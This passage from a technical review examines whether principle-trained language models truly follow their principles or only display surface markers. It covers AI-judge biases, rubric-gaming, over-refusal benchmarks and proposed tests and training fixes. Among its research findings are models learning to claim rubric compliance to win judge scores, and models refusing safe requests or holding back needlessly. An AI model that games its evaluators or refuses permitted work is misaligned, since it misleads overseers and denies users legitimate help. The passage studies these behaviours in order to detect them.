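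People may find lists easier to read, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a mistake. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared models with people on length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 queries for each. A language model rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove the feature. Because both versions in a pair had been rewritten, side effects such as smoother wording were less likely to favour one of them. Three people compared each pair, and the majority decided.

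Preference models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, so reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. Reward models disagreed with people more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. The three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering response in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%.

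The result on vagueness is especially concerning for a principle such as "comprehensive". One vague response says exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being" and lists other benefits, all without explanation. A response like this looks comprehensive because it covers many points, but the reader learns little from any of them.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models as judges on pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred Markdown minus the share in which it preferred prose. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o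 chose it at least 73% of the time. The gap is large, though two annotators are too few for a precise comparison.

The judges differed more on length. Soumik nearly tripled the length of responses without adding facts. Llama and both Gemini models tended to prefer the padded version, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the short one. When the shorter response was a complete answer with its end cut off, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Judges that favor padding can therefore still detect missing content.

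### Judges from 2026

Newer judges have lost some of these biases and gained others. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) runs the same tests on two older models and five from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Each test takes a pair of responses, one better than the other, and adds a feature to one of them. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the judge picks a response after the feature is added to it.

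| Added feature | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding in the worse response | +13 | +2 | −4 to −1 |
| Padding in the better response | +9 | −4 | −19 to −10 |
| Invented citation in the worse response | +12 | −13 | −36 to −14 |
| Invented citation in the better response | +6 | −14 | −39 to −32 |
| Emotional tone in the better response | −16 | −61 | −77 to −55 |
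| Note that most people prefer the worse response | +17 | 0 | +1 to +9 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding and fake citations, while the 2026 judges penalised them. The 2026 judges were also much less sensitive to the order of the responses. Beyond the changes that came from repeating the prompt, swapping the order changed 37 of 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 for GPT-4o, and between one and six for the 2026 judges.

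Some of these penalties may be good judgement. The citations were fake and sometimes implausible, so a judge had reason to distrust them. The emotional rewrites also changed more than tone. An angry answer to an arithmetic problem begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", and many readers would mark it down for that. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may also have made the responses less clear. Only human judgements of the same pairs could show how much of the effect is bias.

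The 2026 judges were good at noticing bad reasoning. In another test, the better response was rewritten to reach the same correct conclusion through nonsense, in one case involving "quantum shopping" and a dragon's scale. After allowing for chance, the 2026 judges kept their original verdict in only 2 to 10 of 100 cases, compared with 35 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But such nonsense is much easier to spot than an answer that sounds modest without being well calibrated.

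These results don't settle how judges treat markers of a principle. Lukassen and colleagues asked judges to pick the better response overall and to ignore length. A judge prompted with "be empathetic" may reward an emotional tone that it would otherwise penalise. They also didn't test the early version of GPT-4 that judged SAMI.

Using several judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In the test of emotional tone, which pair of responses was being judged accounted for 90% of the variation in whether the 2026 judges changed their verdicts, so some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none. The agreement among the four judges that preferred Nam and colleagues' 70B model is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent judges would be.

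Developers may also use weaker judges in training to save money, because training needs many thousands of comparisons. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing text. The 2026 language models cost about 37 times as much per judgement. But putting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. A note about what most people prefer changed 6 of 100 verdicts for Qwen3.8-27B, and 26 and 27 for two decision models built on it. A feature can also shift the probability without changing the verdict, which matters if a developer uses that probability as a reward.

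### When the judge has a checklist

The closest evidence on echoed principles comes from training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a judge to check. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this practice to Constitutional AI, which used the same principles for every task, whereas newer methods often use separate criteria for each prompt. In both cases, the judge compares a response with written criteria, and a model could learn to satisfy the judge without meeting them.

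*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model whose responses increasingly claimed to meet the rubric during reinforcement learning, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation that the prompt asked for. The judge could still give these responses high scores. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged such claims in 3,082 of 4,096 responses. Not all of these claims were false, because a correct answer can also call itself correct. But in 41.2% of the groups of eight responses to the same prompt, the judge gave all eight full marks, so its scores could no longer separate good responses from bad ones in those groups.

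This is much like the recipe that calls itself "detailed and insightful", except that here the model trained directly on the judge's scores for hundreds of steps, which gave it time to learn what the judge would accept. SAMI's model never trained on GPT-4's verdicts, so those verdicts did not cause its echoes, though the echoes may have influenced them.

A judge's preference can also depend on whether it has the rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a judge with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the base model on 78.4%. The preference reversed here, whereas in Govande's experiment SAMI's advantage disappeared when the judge wasn't given the principles.

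Over 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a particular medical fact. The trained model met more of these criteria by writing longer responses with more claims. It did worse on criteria that penalise a response for including something it shouldn't. Some criteria required advice to consult a healthcare provider, and a stock disclaimer satisfies these.

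The judges without a rubric could have been wrong, especially since newer judges tend to penalise padding. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by using one judge with two sets of criteria for medical consultations. After rubric training, the score for coverage rose by five points, but the score for appropriateness, based on physicians' criteria, fell by 28 points to less than half its starting value. The trained model wrote four times as much as the untrained one. Since the same judge gave both scores, the difference must come from the criteria. The problem didn't appear in dialogue and writing, where two separate judges both preferred the model with rubric training.

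A constitution resembles these rubrics when it lists things to include. SAMI's trained model produced a list of pranks that repeats itself. A judge can mark "suggest alternative solutions" as satisfied by such a list without checking whether the suggestions are any good.

### How much the remedies help

A rubric can also guide the judge instead of serving as a training target. Soumik tested this on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one response is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. In one condition, the judge scored the responses on five general criteria, including accuracy and completeness, before choosing. In another, it had to reason step by step. The table shows how often each judge picked the better response.

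| Judge | Simple prompt | Rubric | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 71.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 58.5% | 70.5% |

The rubric made Llama significantly worse and made little difference to the other judges. Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude a great deal, but the other judges' gains are small enough to be chance. Reasoning also reduced the preference for Markdown, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but most of the bias remained. SAMI's evaluation already included a step-by-step comparison, so it had whatever protection such reasoning provides.

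On ordinary questions, the best results came from combining a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and a second judgement with the responses in reverse order. Agreement with people rose from 58% to 69.5% for Claude and from 63.5% to 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. The same combination reduced Llama's accuracy on LLMBar from 66.5% to 53.5%. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested twelve biases and found that even strong models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several.

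Developers can also correct the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues took preference pairs in which neither response had a given feature, rewrote the rejected response to add it, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other response. This reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, without lowering scores on a general benchmark for reward models. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not favoured these two features more than people did, so training against them overcorrected.

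Such training may not carry over to features that the developer didn't think of. Zhang and colleagues tested OffsetBias, a reward model that other researchers had trained to resist several biases, though not biases about format. Its preference for bold text was 77.5%, down from 95.5% in the model it started from, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. A reward model trained against padding and flattery could likewise still favour a response that quotes its constitution.

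## Which tests separate a followed principle from a displayed marker?

A win rate can't separate a followed principle from a displayed marker if the judge rewards the marker, so developers need tests that don't depend on a judge's overall impression. Researchers built most of these tests for other purposes but have run few of them on models trained on principles without labels.

Every test requires the developer to decide in advance what conduct the principle calls for. For "be honest about uncertainty", that conduct might be stating confidence that matches how often the model is right. Without such a decision, almost any difference between two responses can be mistaken for a difference in how well they follow the principle.

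### Guessing the constitution from word counts

The easiest test to run measures how much of the training signal a program could get from vocabulary alone. It comes from research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, false or neither. For SNLI, a large dataset of such pairs, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer, even though the task should be impossible without the premises. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common answer.

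The classifier had learned the crowdworkers' habits. To write a false hypothesis, they often added a negation, as in "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". To write a true one, they replaced a specific word such as "dog" with "animal". Some of these habits probably came from the instructions, whose example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors". A written antithesis could influence a language model in the same way, because it gives the model words to use.

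Text written by language models has similar clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the test on hypotheses from language models and again found that classifiers could do well without the premise. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also worked much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI's, which suggests that the models produce similar patterns.

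To apply the test to principle training, a developer has the model answer perhaps 1,000 queries under a principle and again under its antithesis. A classifier then learns to guess the constitution from counts of words and word pairs, along with length and layout. The developer tests it on responses to new queries. If the two constitutions are equally likely, the classifier's average cross-entropy $L$, in nats, gives a lower bound on the information in these surface features:

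$$I(\text{surface features}; C) \ge \ln 2 - L$$

Suppose the loss is 0.10, so the surface features carry at least 0.59 nats. If SAMI's own estimate for the same responses is 0.62, counting words recovers 95% of it. The estimate is then almost no evidence that the model learned anything beyond vocabulary.

This result wouldn't prove that the substance is missing, because word counts can also reflect substance. For example, a reply about lock-picking that recommends a locksmith contains the word "locksmith". But the classifier isn't given the query, and some conduct can't be assessed without it. Whether an answer hedges in the right place, for instance, depends on how hard the question is. If the classifier still recovers nearly all the information for a principle like honesty about uncertainty, the responses probably differ in ways that have little to do with the question.

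Gururangan and colleagues also divided the test data into easy examples, which their classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading inference models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. A developer could similarly recalculate a win rate using only responses whose constitution the word classifier can't identify. A fall from 70% to about 50% would suggest the judge had mainly rewarded surface features.

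Selecting hard examples can create new clues, though. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, removing every false hypothesis that contains "no" turns "no" into a sign that the hypothesis isn't false. The classifier's weights help identify such words. Even when the surface classifier is a neural network, simple word features may explain much of what it does. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), single words and negations predicted with over 78% accuracy which hypotheses such a network would label confidently.

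Fränken and colleagues don't report a surface-only baseline for SAMI. It would need only saved responses and an ordinary laptop.

### Finding the signal token by token

If a developer can get the model's token probabilities, the log-probability ratio between two constitutions $c$ and $c'$ divides exactly among the tokens of a response:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x, c)}{\pi(y \mid x, c')} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, c', y_{<t})}$$

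Here $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before $y_t$, and each term measures how strongly one token indicates $c$. Two 60-token responses could both total 6 nats, one with 0.1 nats from every token and the other with 5 nats from its first four tokens and 1 nat from the remaining 56. The second pattern suggests a stock opening. SAMI already calculates these token probabilities before summing them, so the analysis needs almost no extra computation.

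Seneque and colleagues compare the margins for positive and negative principles to find "leaky negatives", negative principles that accidentally fit the desired behaviour. But these margins are totals, so a wide one would make a pair of principles look well separated even if a single phrase accounted for all of it.

*Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PerContrast, a similar method for personalised answers. It calculates each token's log probability with the user's details in the prompt, then subtracts the token's log probability without them. In one test example, the user likes to sew and the answer says "I usually stitch clothes or crafts". A good method should pick out "stitch", although the word isn't in the user's profile.

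Zhang and colleagues tested PerContrast on 100 short answers containing about 800 tokens, of which about 200 reflected the user's details. GPT-4o marked these personal tokens and people checked them. The researchers counted every token that PerContrast scored above 1 nat as personal. With this threshold, PerContrast did better than matching words with the profile, which found only 26.5% of the personal tokens, and better than asking the same language model to pick the words. PerContrast's mistakes were mostly on tokens scoring near the threshold.

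A high score shows that a token depends on the context, but not whether it is part of the substance. In one of Zhang and colleagues' illustrations, the user's earlier posts open with "No joke", and a well-personalised post opens the same way. The user wants that opening when the goal is to imitate their style. Under a principle about honesty, a stock opening with the same score would be a marker. So someone has to read the high-scoring tokens and decide whether each is substance or a marker.

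Token order can also mislead, because an opening such as "Ahoy, matey" lowers the scores of later pirate words. Deleting the opening and scoring the rest again is a useful check. If the total for the rest rises from 1 nat to 4, the remaining text also contains information that had been credited to the opening. Omissions are harder to detect because they have no tokens to score. A summary that drops the main point may have no low-scoring token where the point should have been.

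Zhang and colleagues applied PerContrast to user profiles, not constitutions. Replacing the profile with a principle is straightforward, but the 1-nat threshold might not suit principles.

### Crossing the marker with the substance

Crossed edits vary the marker and the substance separately. For each query, the developer prepares four versions of a response (with both features, only the marker, only the substance, or neither) and calculates the log-probability ratio between the principle and its antithesis for each one.

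Suppose the principle is "be honest about uncertainty" and the antithesis is "sound certain about everything". A user asks when a village church was built. The model gets this kind of question right about half the time. The log ratios below are invented. A positive number means the response is more probable under the principle than under the antithesis.

| Version | Response | Log ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|
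| Both | I may be mistaken, so please check this. There is about a 50% chance that it was 1843. | 6.0 |
| Marker only | I may be mistaken, so please check this. It was 1843. | 5.1 |
| Substance only | There is about a 50% chance that it was 1843. | 1.0 |
| Neither | It was 1843. | 0.1 |

Adding the disclaimer raises the log ratio by 5.0 (the marker effect), whether the calibrated estimate is present (6.0 − 1.0) or not (5.1 − 0.1). Adding the estimate raises it by 0.9 (the substance effect), with the disclaimer (6.0 − 5.1) or without it (1.0 − 0.1). The model therefore links the principle much more strongly with the disclaimer than with the estimate. A real test would average these effects over a few hundred queries.

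The log ratio is better to report than the loss, because the loss hardly changes once a marker works. In the half of SAMI's loss that compares constitutions, adding the estimate reduces the loss by 0.33 without the disclaimer but by only 0.0036 with it.

The two effects may also depend on each other. If the version with both features had scored 5.2, the estimate would add 0.9 without the disclaimer but only 0.1 with it. The average effect of 0.5 would hide how little the estimate adds when the disclaimer is present. Developers should therefore publish all four average scores.

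A large marker effect isn't enough to show that training caused a shortcut, because the base model may already have had the same effect. The developer should test both models. The log ratios measure which features the model associates with a principle, not how often it produces them. A model might strongly associate the disclaimer with honesty but rarely write it, so the developer should also count the marker and the substance in the model's own responses.

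An AI judge with the constitution in its prompt can compare the same four versions, which would measure how much an echoed phrase affects the judge. The sample pumpkin pie recipes from Fränken et al. would be a good place to start, because "detailed and insightful" is easy to delete from one recipe and add to the other. Fränken et al. don't report a crossed test with either the trained model or the judge.

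### Correcting for imperfect edits

People can write the four versions by hand for a few dozen queries. For hundreds, a developer will probably use a language model, which tends to change more than it was told to. When told to remove a disclaimer, it may also correct the spelling or reword a sentence. Comparing the original with the rewrite would then mix the effects of these edits with the effect of the disclaimer.

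Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose rewriting twice. The method estimates how much an attribute of a response changes its score from a reward model. Let $R$ be the score and $y$ a response that has the attribute. One rewrite removes the attribute to give $y'$, and another rewrite restores it to give $y''$. The usual estimate is $R(y) - R(y')$, but RATE uses

$$R(y'') - R(y')$$

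For a response that starts without the attribute, the steps run in the opposite order. The rewriter produced both of the texts being compared, so its incidental changes should cancel out on average.

Reber and colleagues tested this on an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added spelling mistakes only to the reviews that did. The table shows one of these reviews, with mistakes in 30% of its words.

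| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel | Yes | No | Yes |
| Spelling mistakes | Many | None | None |
| Reward | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which makes the vowel look harmful. The double-rewrite estimate is zero. As Reber and colleagues added more mistakes across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while RATE's double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

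In another test, they used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of length, which should also have been near zero. They made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. Comparing the average scores of long and short reviews produced a large false effect. Using a single rewrite did much better, but its estimate became more negative as this correlation strengthened, while RATE's again stayed near zero.

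RATE also reduced the apparent effect of length on several leading reward models, so part of the length bias in earlier evaluations may have come from other features of long responses.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's incidental changes do not depend on whether it is adding or removing the attribute. The second is that the effect of those changes on the score adds to the attribute's effect.

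Editing the substance of a principle could easily violate the first assumption. A rewriter can remove "about a 50% chance" but may lack the information to restore the correct percentage. If it writes 90%, the second rewrite looks like a calibrated estimate but gives the wrong probability. A person should therefore check a sample of rewrites in each direction, and a developer who knows the correct estimate should give it to the rewriter.

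For crossed edits, the simplest precaution is to use four rewritten versions and leave out the original. Bharadwaj and colleagues took a similar precaution when they tested AI judges. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 for the first and second rewrites of 25,000 film reviews, so rewriting 250 responses of similar length twice would cost about 60 cents. They applied RATE to reward models and a sentiment classifier, not to a model trained on principles. The calculation should also work for such a model, because a log ratio is also a single number for each response.

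### Changing the constitution's wording

Rewording a principle tests whether the model has learned the principle or only particular words in it. The developer rewrites a principle that asks for "detailed and insightful" answers as, for example, "give thorough answers that teach the reader something", then generates new responses. If the model has learned the principle, the depth of its answers should change little. If it only copies the principle's words, the old phrase should disappear and "thorough" may take its place, with the explanations no deeper than before.

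Fränken and colleagues could have run such a test, because their two principle writers worded the same summarisation principles differently. They could have trained a model on one set and had it write summaries under the other, but the paper reports results only for models evaluated with the wording they were trained on. The held-out principles differ in meaning as well as wording, so results on them don't isolate the effect of wording.

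A new wording can accidentally change what a principle requires. "Teach the reader something" may require more background than "insightful" does. Several paraphrases are better than one, and someone who hasn't seen the results should check that they require the same conduct.

A related test deletes every word found in either constitution from both responses before scoring them. If each response lost only the words from its own constitution, the gaps could reveal which constitution the model had. If the log ratio falls from 6 nats to 0.5, copied words accounted for most of it. If it hardly changes, the model wasn't relying on exact copying, but it could still be using synonyms, which this test misses. PerContrast's comparison with word matching suggests that this limitation is serious, since nearly three quarters of the personal tokens didn't match words in the profile.

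Deleting words also damages sentences, and a model may assign odd probabilities to broken text, so replacing the words with neutral ones is usually better. For a principle such as "talk like a pirate", neither version of the test makes sense, because removing the vocabulary also removes the substance.

### Harmless requests with alarming words

The tests so far check for markers in the response. A model can also rely on markers in the request, for example by refusing whenever it contains a word like "kill". *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with 250 safe questions, including "Where can I buy a can of coke?" and questions about building a weapon in Minecraft or killing time. Another 200 questions are unsafe counterparts with small changes, such as asking about killing a person instead of a Python process.

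The unsafe questions are necessary because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. An early Mistral 7B chat model refused or partly refused only 1.6% of the safe questions, but it fully answered 64% of the unsafe ones. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 (2023) fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words.

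To test a model trained on a "harmless" constitution, the developer would ask safe and unsafe questions that all contain alarming words. A model that follows the principle refuses only the unsafe questions, while one that relies on the alarming words refuses both kinds. The developer should also count unnecessary warnings, because a model can display a marker where the principle doesn't apply without refusing to answer. For example, it might explain how to kill a Python process but begin with a paragraph about violence.

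Scoring has to consider more than wording. Röttger and colleagues found that a program that looked for standard refusal openings mistook GPT-4's reply about disposing of a dead hamster for a refusal, because it began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". Among SAMI's sample responses, such a program would miss the refusal to explain lock-picking, which opens with "I understand your request". A program that searched whole replies for refusal phrases would wrongly count the reply about pen pranks as a refusal, because it says "I cannot provide" before providing five ideas.

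*When Safety Becomes an Outlier* (2026) instead uses GPT-4o to judge whether a response refuses, and counts a polite redirection as a refusal. By this measure, a model trained with one fixed refusal message refused 9.2% of XSTest's safe questions and 76.0% of its unsafe ones.

Older tests of this kind leave little room to tell current models apart. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) describes the classic sets of harmless requests as close to saturated, having given six production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the prompts from ten public test sets, including XSTest, in August 2026. Newer sets can be harder. In *FalseReject* (2025), eight older models refused an average of 12.1% of requests on XSTest and 40.65% on the paper's own set of harmless requests.

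A low score on XSTest may therefore be a poor predictor of how a model handles new requests. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares models' results on existing tests with their results on newly generated ones and finds a weak negative correlation for XSTest. On the new tests, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more benign ones. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the benign requests. Röttger and colleagues had warned that passing XSTest doesn't establish a general strength, even though failing it reveals a weakness.

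Fränken and colleagues didn't measure false refusals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a similar case, uses XSTest and another refusal test on models given a persona during pretraining.

Developers can write similar traps for other principles, such as hedging only when the answer is uncertain. A model should answer "What does Heisenberg's uncertainty principle state?" firmly, even though the question contains the word "uncertainty". It should be cautious when asked "How many people lived in Antioch in the year 100?", which contains no such word. A model that hedges only on the first question is responding to vocabulary.

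### Tasks in which tone earns nothing

The most direct test gives the model a task whose outcome depends only on its conduct. A test of honesty about uncertainty, for example, could give the model questions with known answers and let it either answer each one or pass it to a person. A program gives one point for a correct answer, subtracts two for a wrong one and gives nothing for passing.

Suppose the model can answer all of 50 easy questions and half of 50 hard ones. If it answers everything, it earns 50 points on the easy questions and loses 25 on the hard ones, so it scores 25 whether or not it adds disclaimers. If it recognises the hard questions and passes them on, it scores 50. The developer should compare results under the principle and its antithesis, since a model that scores 50 under both may be well calibrated without following either constitution.

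Agent tasks can test a wider range of conduct. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) gives models workplace situations in which they must decide whether to proceed with an action or hold back. A model that always holds back scores 47.2%, and one that always proceeds scores 52.8%. A test needs both kinds of case because, without situations that call for action, a model that always held back would appear to have good judgement. Across 30 combinations of model and settings, models held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, but proceeded in only 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back.

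These tasks have confounds too. A model that follows the principle can still fail because it lacks the ability. A model can also appear to improve because it has learned to put its answer where the scoring program reads it, as may have happened with UpSkill's results on mathematics. The prompt should specify the same answer format under every constitution, and the developer should count unreadable answers separately.

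This is the only kind of test researchers have run on label-free models. Nam and colleagues' mathematics and science benchmarks had checkable answers, as did Govande's mathematics experiment. These results measure accuracy, but they don't show whether a model is honest about uncertainty or harmless without being evasive.

*Open Character Training* (2025) comes closer to principles about character. It trains eleven personas with methods that include Constitutional AI, and evaluates them by revealed preferences instead of self-descriptions, which avoids rewarding a model for claiming a trait. However, tone is a large part of how a model displays a trait such as humour, so no test of that trait can ignore tone completely.

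### Comparing internal representations

A model's activations might show whether it distinguishes responses by their markers or their substance. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, developed a method that could help. They give the same sentences to two models, measure the distance between each pair of sentences in each model's activations, and calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. A high correlation means that both models represent the same pairs of sentences as relatively similar.

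To find out what the agreement between the two models depends on, Wu and Khosla alter the sentences for one model. They measure that model's distance from each original sentence to the altered version of every other sentence, then compare these distances with the other model's original ones. If the correlation stays the same, the agreement didn't depend much on the feature they changed.

Wu and Khosla applied this to 16 language models. Swapping who did what, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", barely changed the agreement. Neither did changing the order of events or the structure of clauses. They conclude that agreement on these sentences rests largely on shared words. Changes to negation, such as replacing "nobody" with "a person", reduced the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18.

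The words were only part of the explanation, however. In a separate experiment, paraphrasing reduced the correlation slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44, while keeping every word but scrambling the order reduced it to 0.22.

A developer could adapt the method by training two copies of a model on the same principle and giving them responses written under both the principle and its antithesis. For one copy, the developer would exchange the markers between the two groups of responses while keeping the substance fixed, then exchange the substance while keeping the markers fixed. If exchanging markers reduced the correlation from 0.50 to 0.20 and exchanging substance reduced it only to 0.48, the models' shared representations would depend mainly on the markers. Both groups are needed because, if every response had the same marker, removing it might shift all the activations together and leave the ranking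 of distances almost unchanged.

The result would still be hard to interpret. Wu and Khosla averaged activations over all the tokens in a sentence, so a ten-word disclaimer could influence the average more than a percentage, regardless of how the model uses either. They also found that models agree much less about very similar texts. On ordinary web text, the correlation was about 0.10 among the closest neighbours and 0.53 overall. Responses to the same query may be close neighbours, which would make their differences hard to measure. A feature's presence in the activations also doesn't prove that the model uses it to choose its response. Wu and Khosla studied existing models, not models trained to follow constitutions.

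### An order for a small team

A small team should first write down the conduct each principle requires and choose a task that measures it. Doing this before reading the trained model's responses prevents the team from choosing a definition the model already satisfies. The team should save responses from the base and trained models under both constitutions, since most of the tests can use them.

The word-count classifier comes next, then the token scores. Both use the saved responses, and together they produce a list of likely markers. Rewording the constitution also takes little effort, although it requires new responses. If all the suspicious phrases change with the wording while the behavior stays the same, the phrases may be harmless decoration.

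The team should then run the conduct task even if the earlier results look good, because the earlier tests can miss a marker that nobody has listed. For principles about harm, this stage should include new keyword traps as well as XSTest. If conduct improves under the principle and worsens under the antithesis, the model has learned something of substance, whatever phrases it also uses.

Crossed edits are most useful when conduct doesn't improve, or when a principle such as empathy has no checkable task. They take more work because someone has to read the rewrites, but about 200 queries with the two or three most likely markers would be manageable. The comparison of representations should come last because it requires access to the model's activations and a second trained copy, and the team would still need a conduct test even if the result were clear.

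## Which changes to training reduce reliance on markers?

Nobody has directly measured whether a change to SAMI or MIPO makes a model rely less on surface markers. The best evidence comes from image encoders, where researchers can measure each feature separately, and from related methods for training language models.

### Changing the training pairs

The simplest change is to drop responses that contain a known marker, as Fränken and colleagues did with dialogue responses that began with "I'm sorry". This takes almost no effort, but it works only on phrases the developer has already noticed, and the trained model's replies printed in the paper opened with other stock phrases. A filter can also create a new marker. If it removes more apologies from responses written under the "harmless" constitution than from those written under the harmful one, an apology becomes a sign of the harmful constitution.

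Developers can also use hard negatives, which are mismatched responses that share the marker but differ in substance. In the earlier invented example about the age of a village church, the log ratio between the honesty principle and its antithesis was 6.0 nats for an answer with a disclaimer and a calibrated estimate, 5.1 with only the disclaimer, and 0.1 with neither. If the honest answer in a SAMI pair has both features and the overconfident one has neither, their log ratios differ by 5.9 nats, 5.0 of which come from the disclaimer. If the developer adds the disclaimer to the overconfident answer too, the difference falls to 0.9 nats, all of it from the estimate.

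The edited pair would also weaken the model's link between the disclaimer and the principle. The overconfident answer belongs to the antithesis, but with the disclaimer it is 5.1 nats more likely under the principle. SAMI's loss therefore pushes on that answer with a strength of about 0.99, out of a maximum of one. Training would make the answer more likely under the antithesis and less likely under the principle, until the disclaimer favours neither and the estimate is the main difference left.

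The drawback is that the model also learns to add disclaimers when its constitution requires it to sound certain. Robinson and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in image encoders. They made the comparisons harder by lowering the temperature and by choosing mismatched images that the encoder already placed close to the original. The encoders represented colour well and shape and texture badly when the comparisons were easy. Harder comparisons improved how well they represented shape and texture but made colour worse. This fits their proof that an encoder with the minimum loss suppresses any feature that stays constant within a comparison.

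A developer could try to avoid this by adding the disclaimer to both responses in half the pairs and removing it from both in the other half. The disclaimer would then carry no information about the constitution, and the model would still see good answers without it. This is only a proposal, and the responses would need careful rewriting, because text the model is unlikely to produce can cause other damage, as the developers of Index SLM found with refusals written by people. It would also weaken the training signal, and Nam and colleagues warn that when prompts or contexts are too similar, the contrast may be too weak for the model to learn from.

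More varied principles can stop one marker from working everywhere, but variety doesn't guarantee differences in substance. When Shah and colleagues increased the number of strategies in UpSkill from 5 to 10 or 20, the model was no more likely to solve a problem in at least one attempt. They suggest that many of the word problems have only one or two broad solutions, so the extra strategies were redundant or unhelpful. Similarly, many questions leave little room for a principle to change the answer.

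Varying the wording of each principle may be more useful. The model could write its response under a constitution that asks for "detailed and insightful" answers, and SAMI could then score it under one that asks for "thorough answers that teach the reader something". Copying "detailed and insightful" would help less because those words wouldn't be in the scoring prompt. The phrase could still be more likely under the paraphrase than under the antithesis, so this would weaken the shortcut but not remove it. It would take little work beyond writing the paraphrases, but it is untested.

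### Making an easy feature less sufficient

Robinson and colleagues designed implicit feature modification (IFM) to improve neglected features without making the others worse. Images are hard to edit one feature at a time, so IFM changes the points the encoder outputs for them. In each comparison, it moves the matching image's point away from the original image's point and the mismatched images' points towards it. These moves raise the loss more than any others of the same size, and they weaken whatever features the encoder was using to find the match.

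Let $s^+$ be the similarity between the original image and its match, $s_i^-$ its similarity to mismatched image $i$, $\tau$ the temperature and $\varepsilon$ the size of the move. The modified loss is

$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log \frac{e^{(s^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{(s_i^- + \varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

The encoder trains on the average of this loss and the ordinary one, which favors keeping its existing features while it learns others. The method adds two lines of code and no noticeable computing time.

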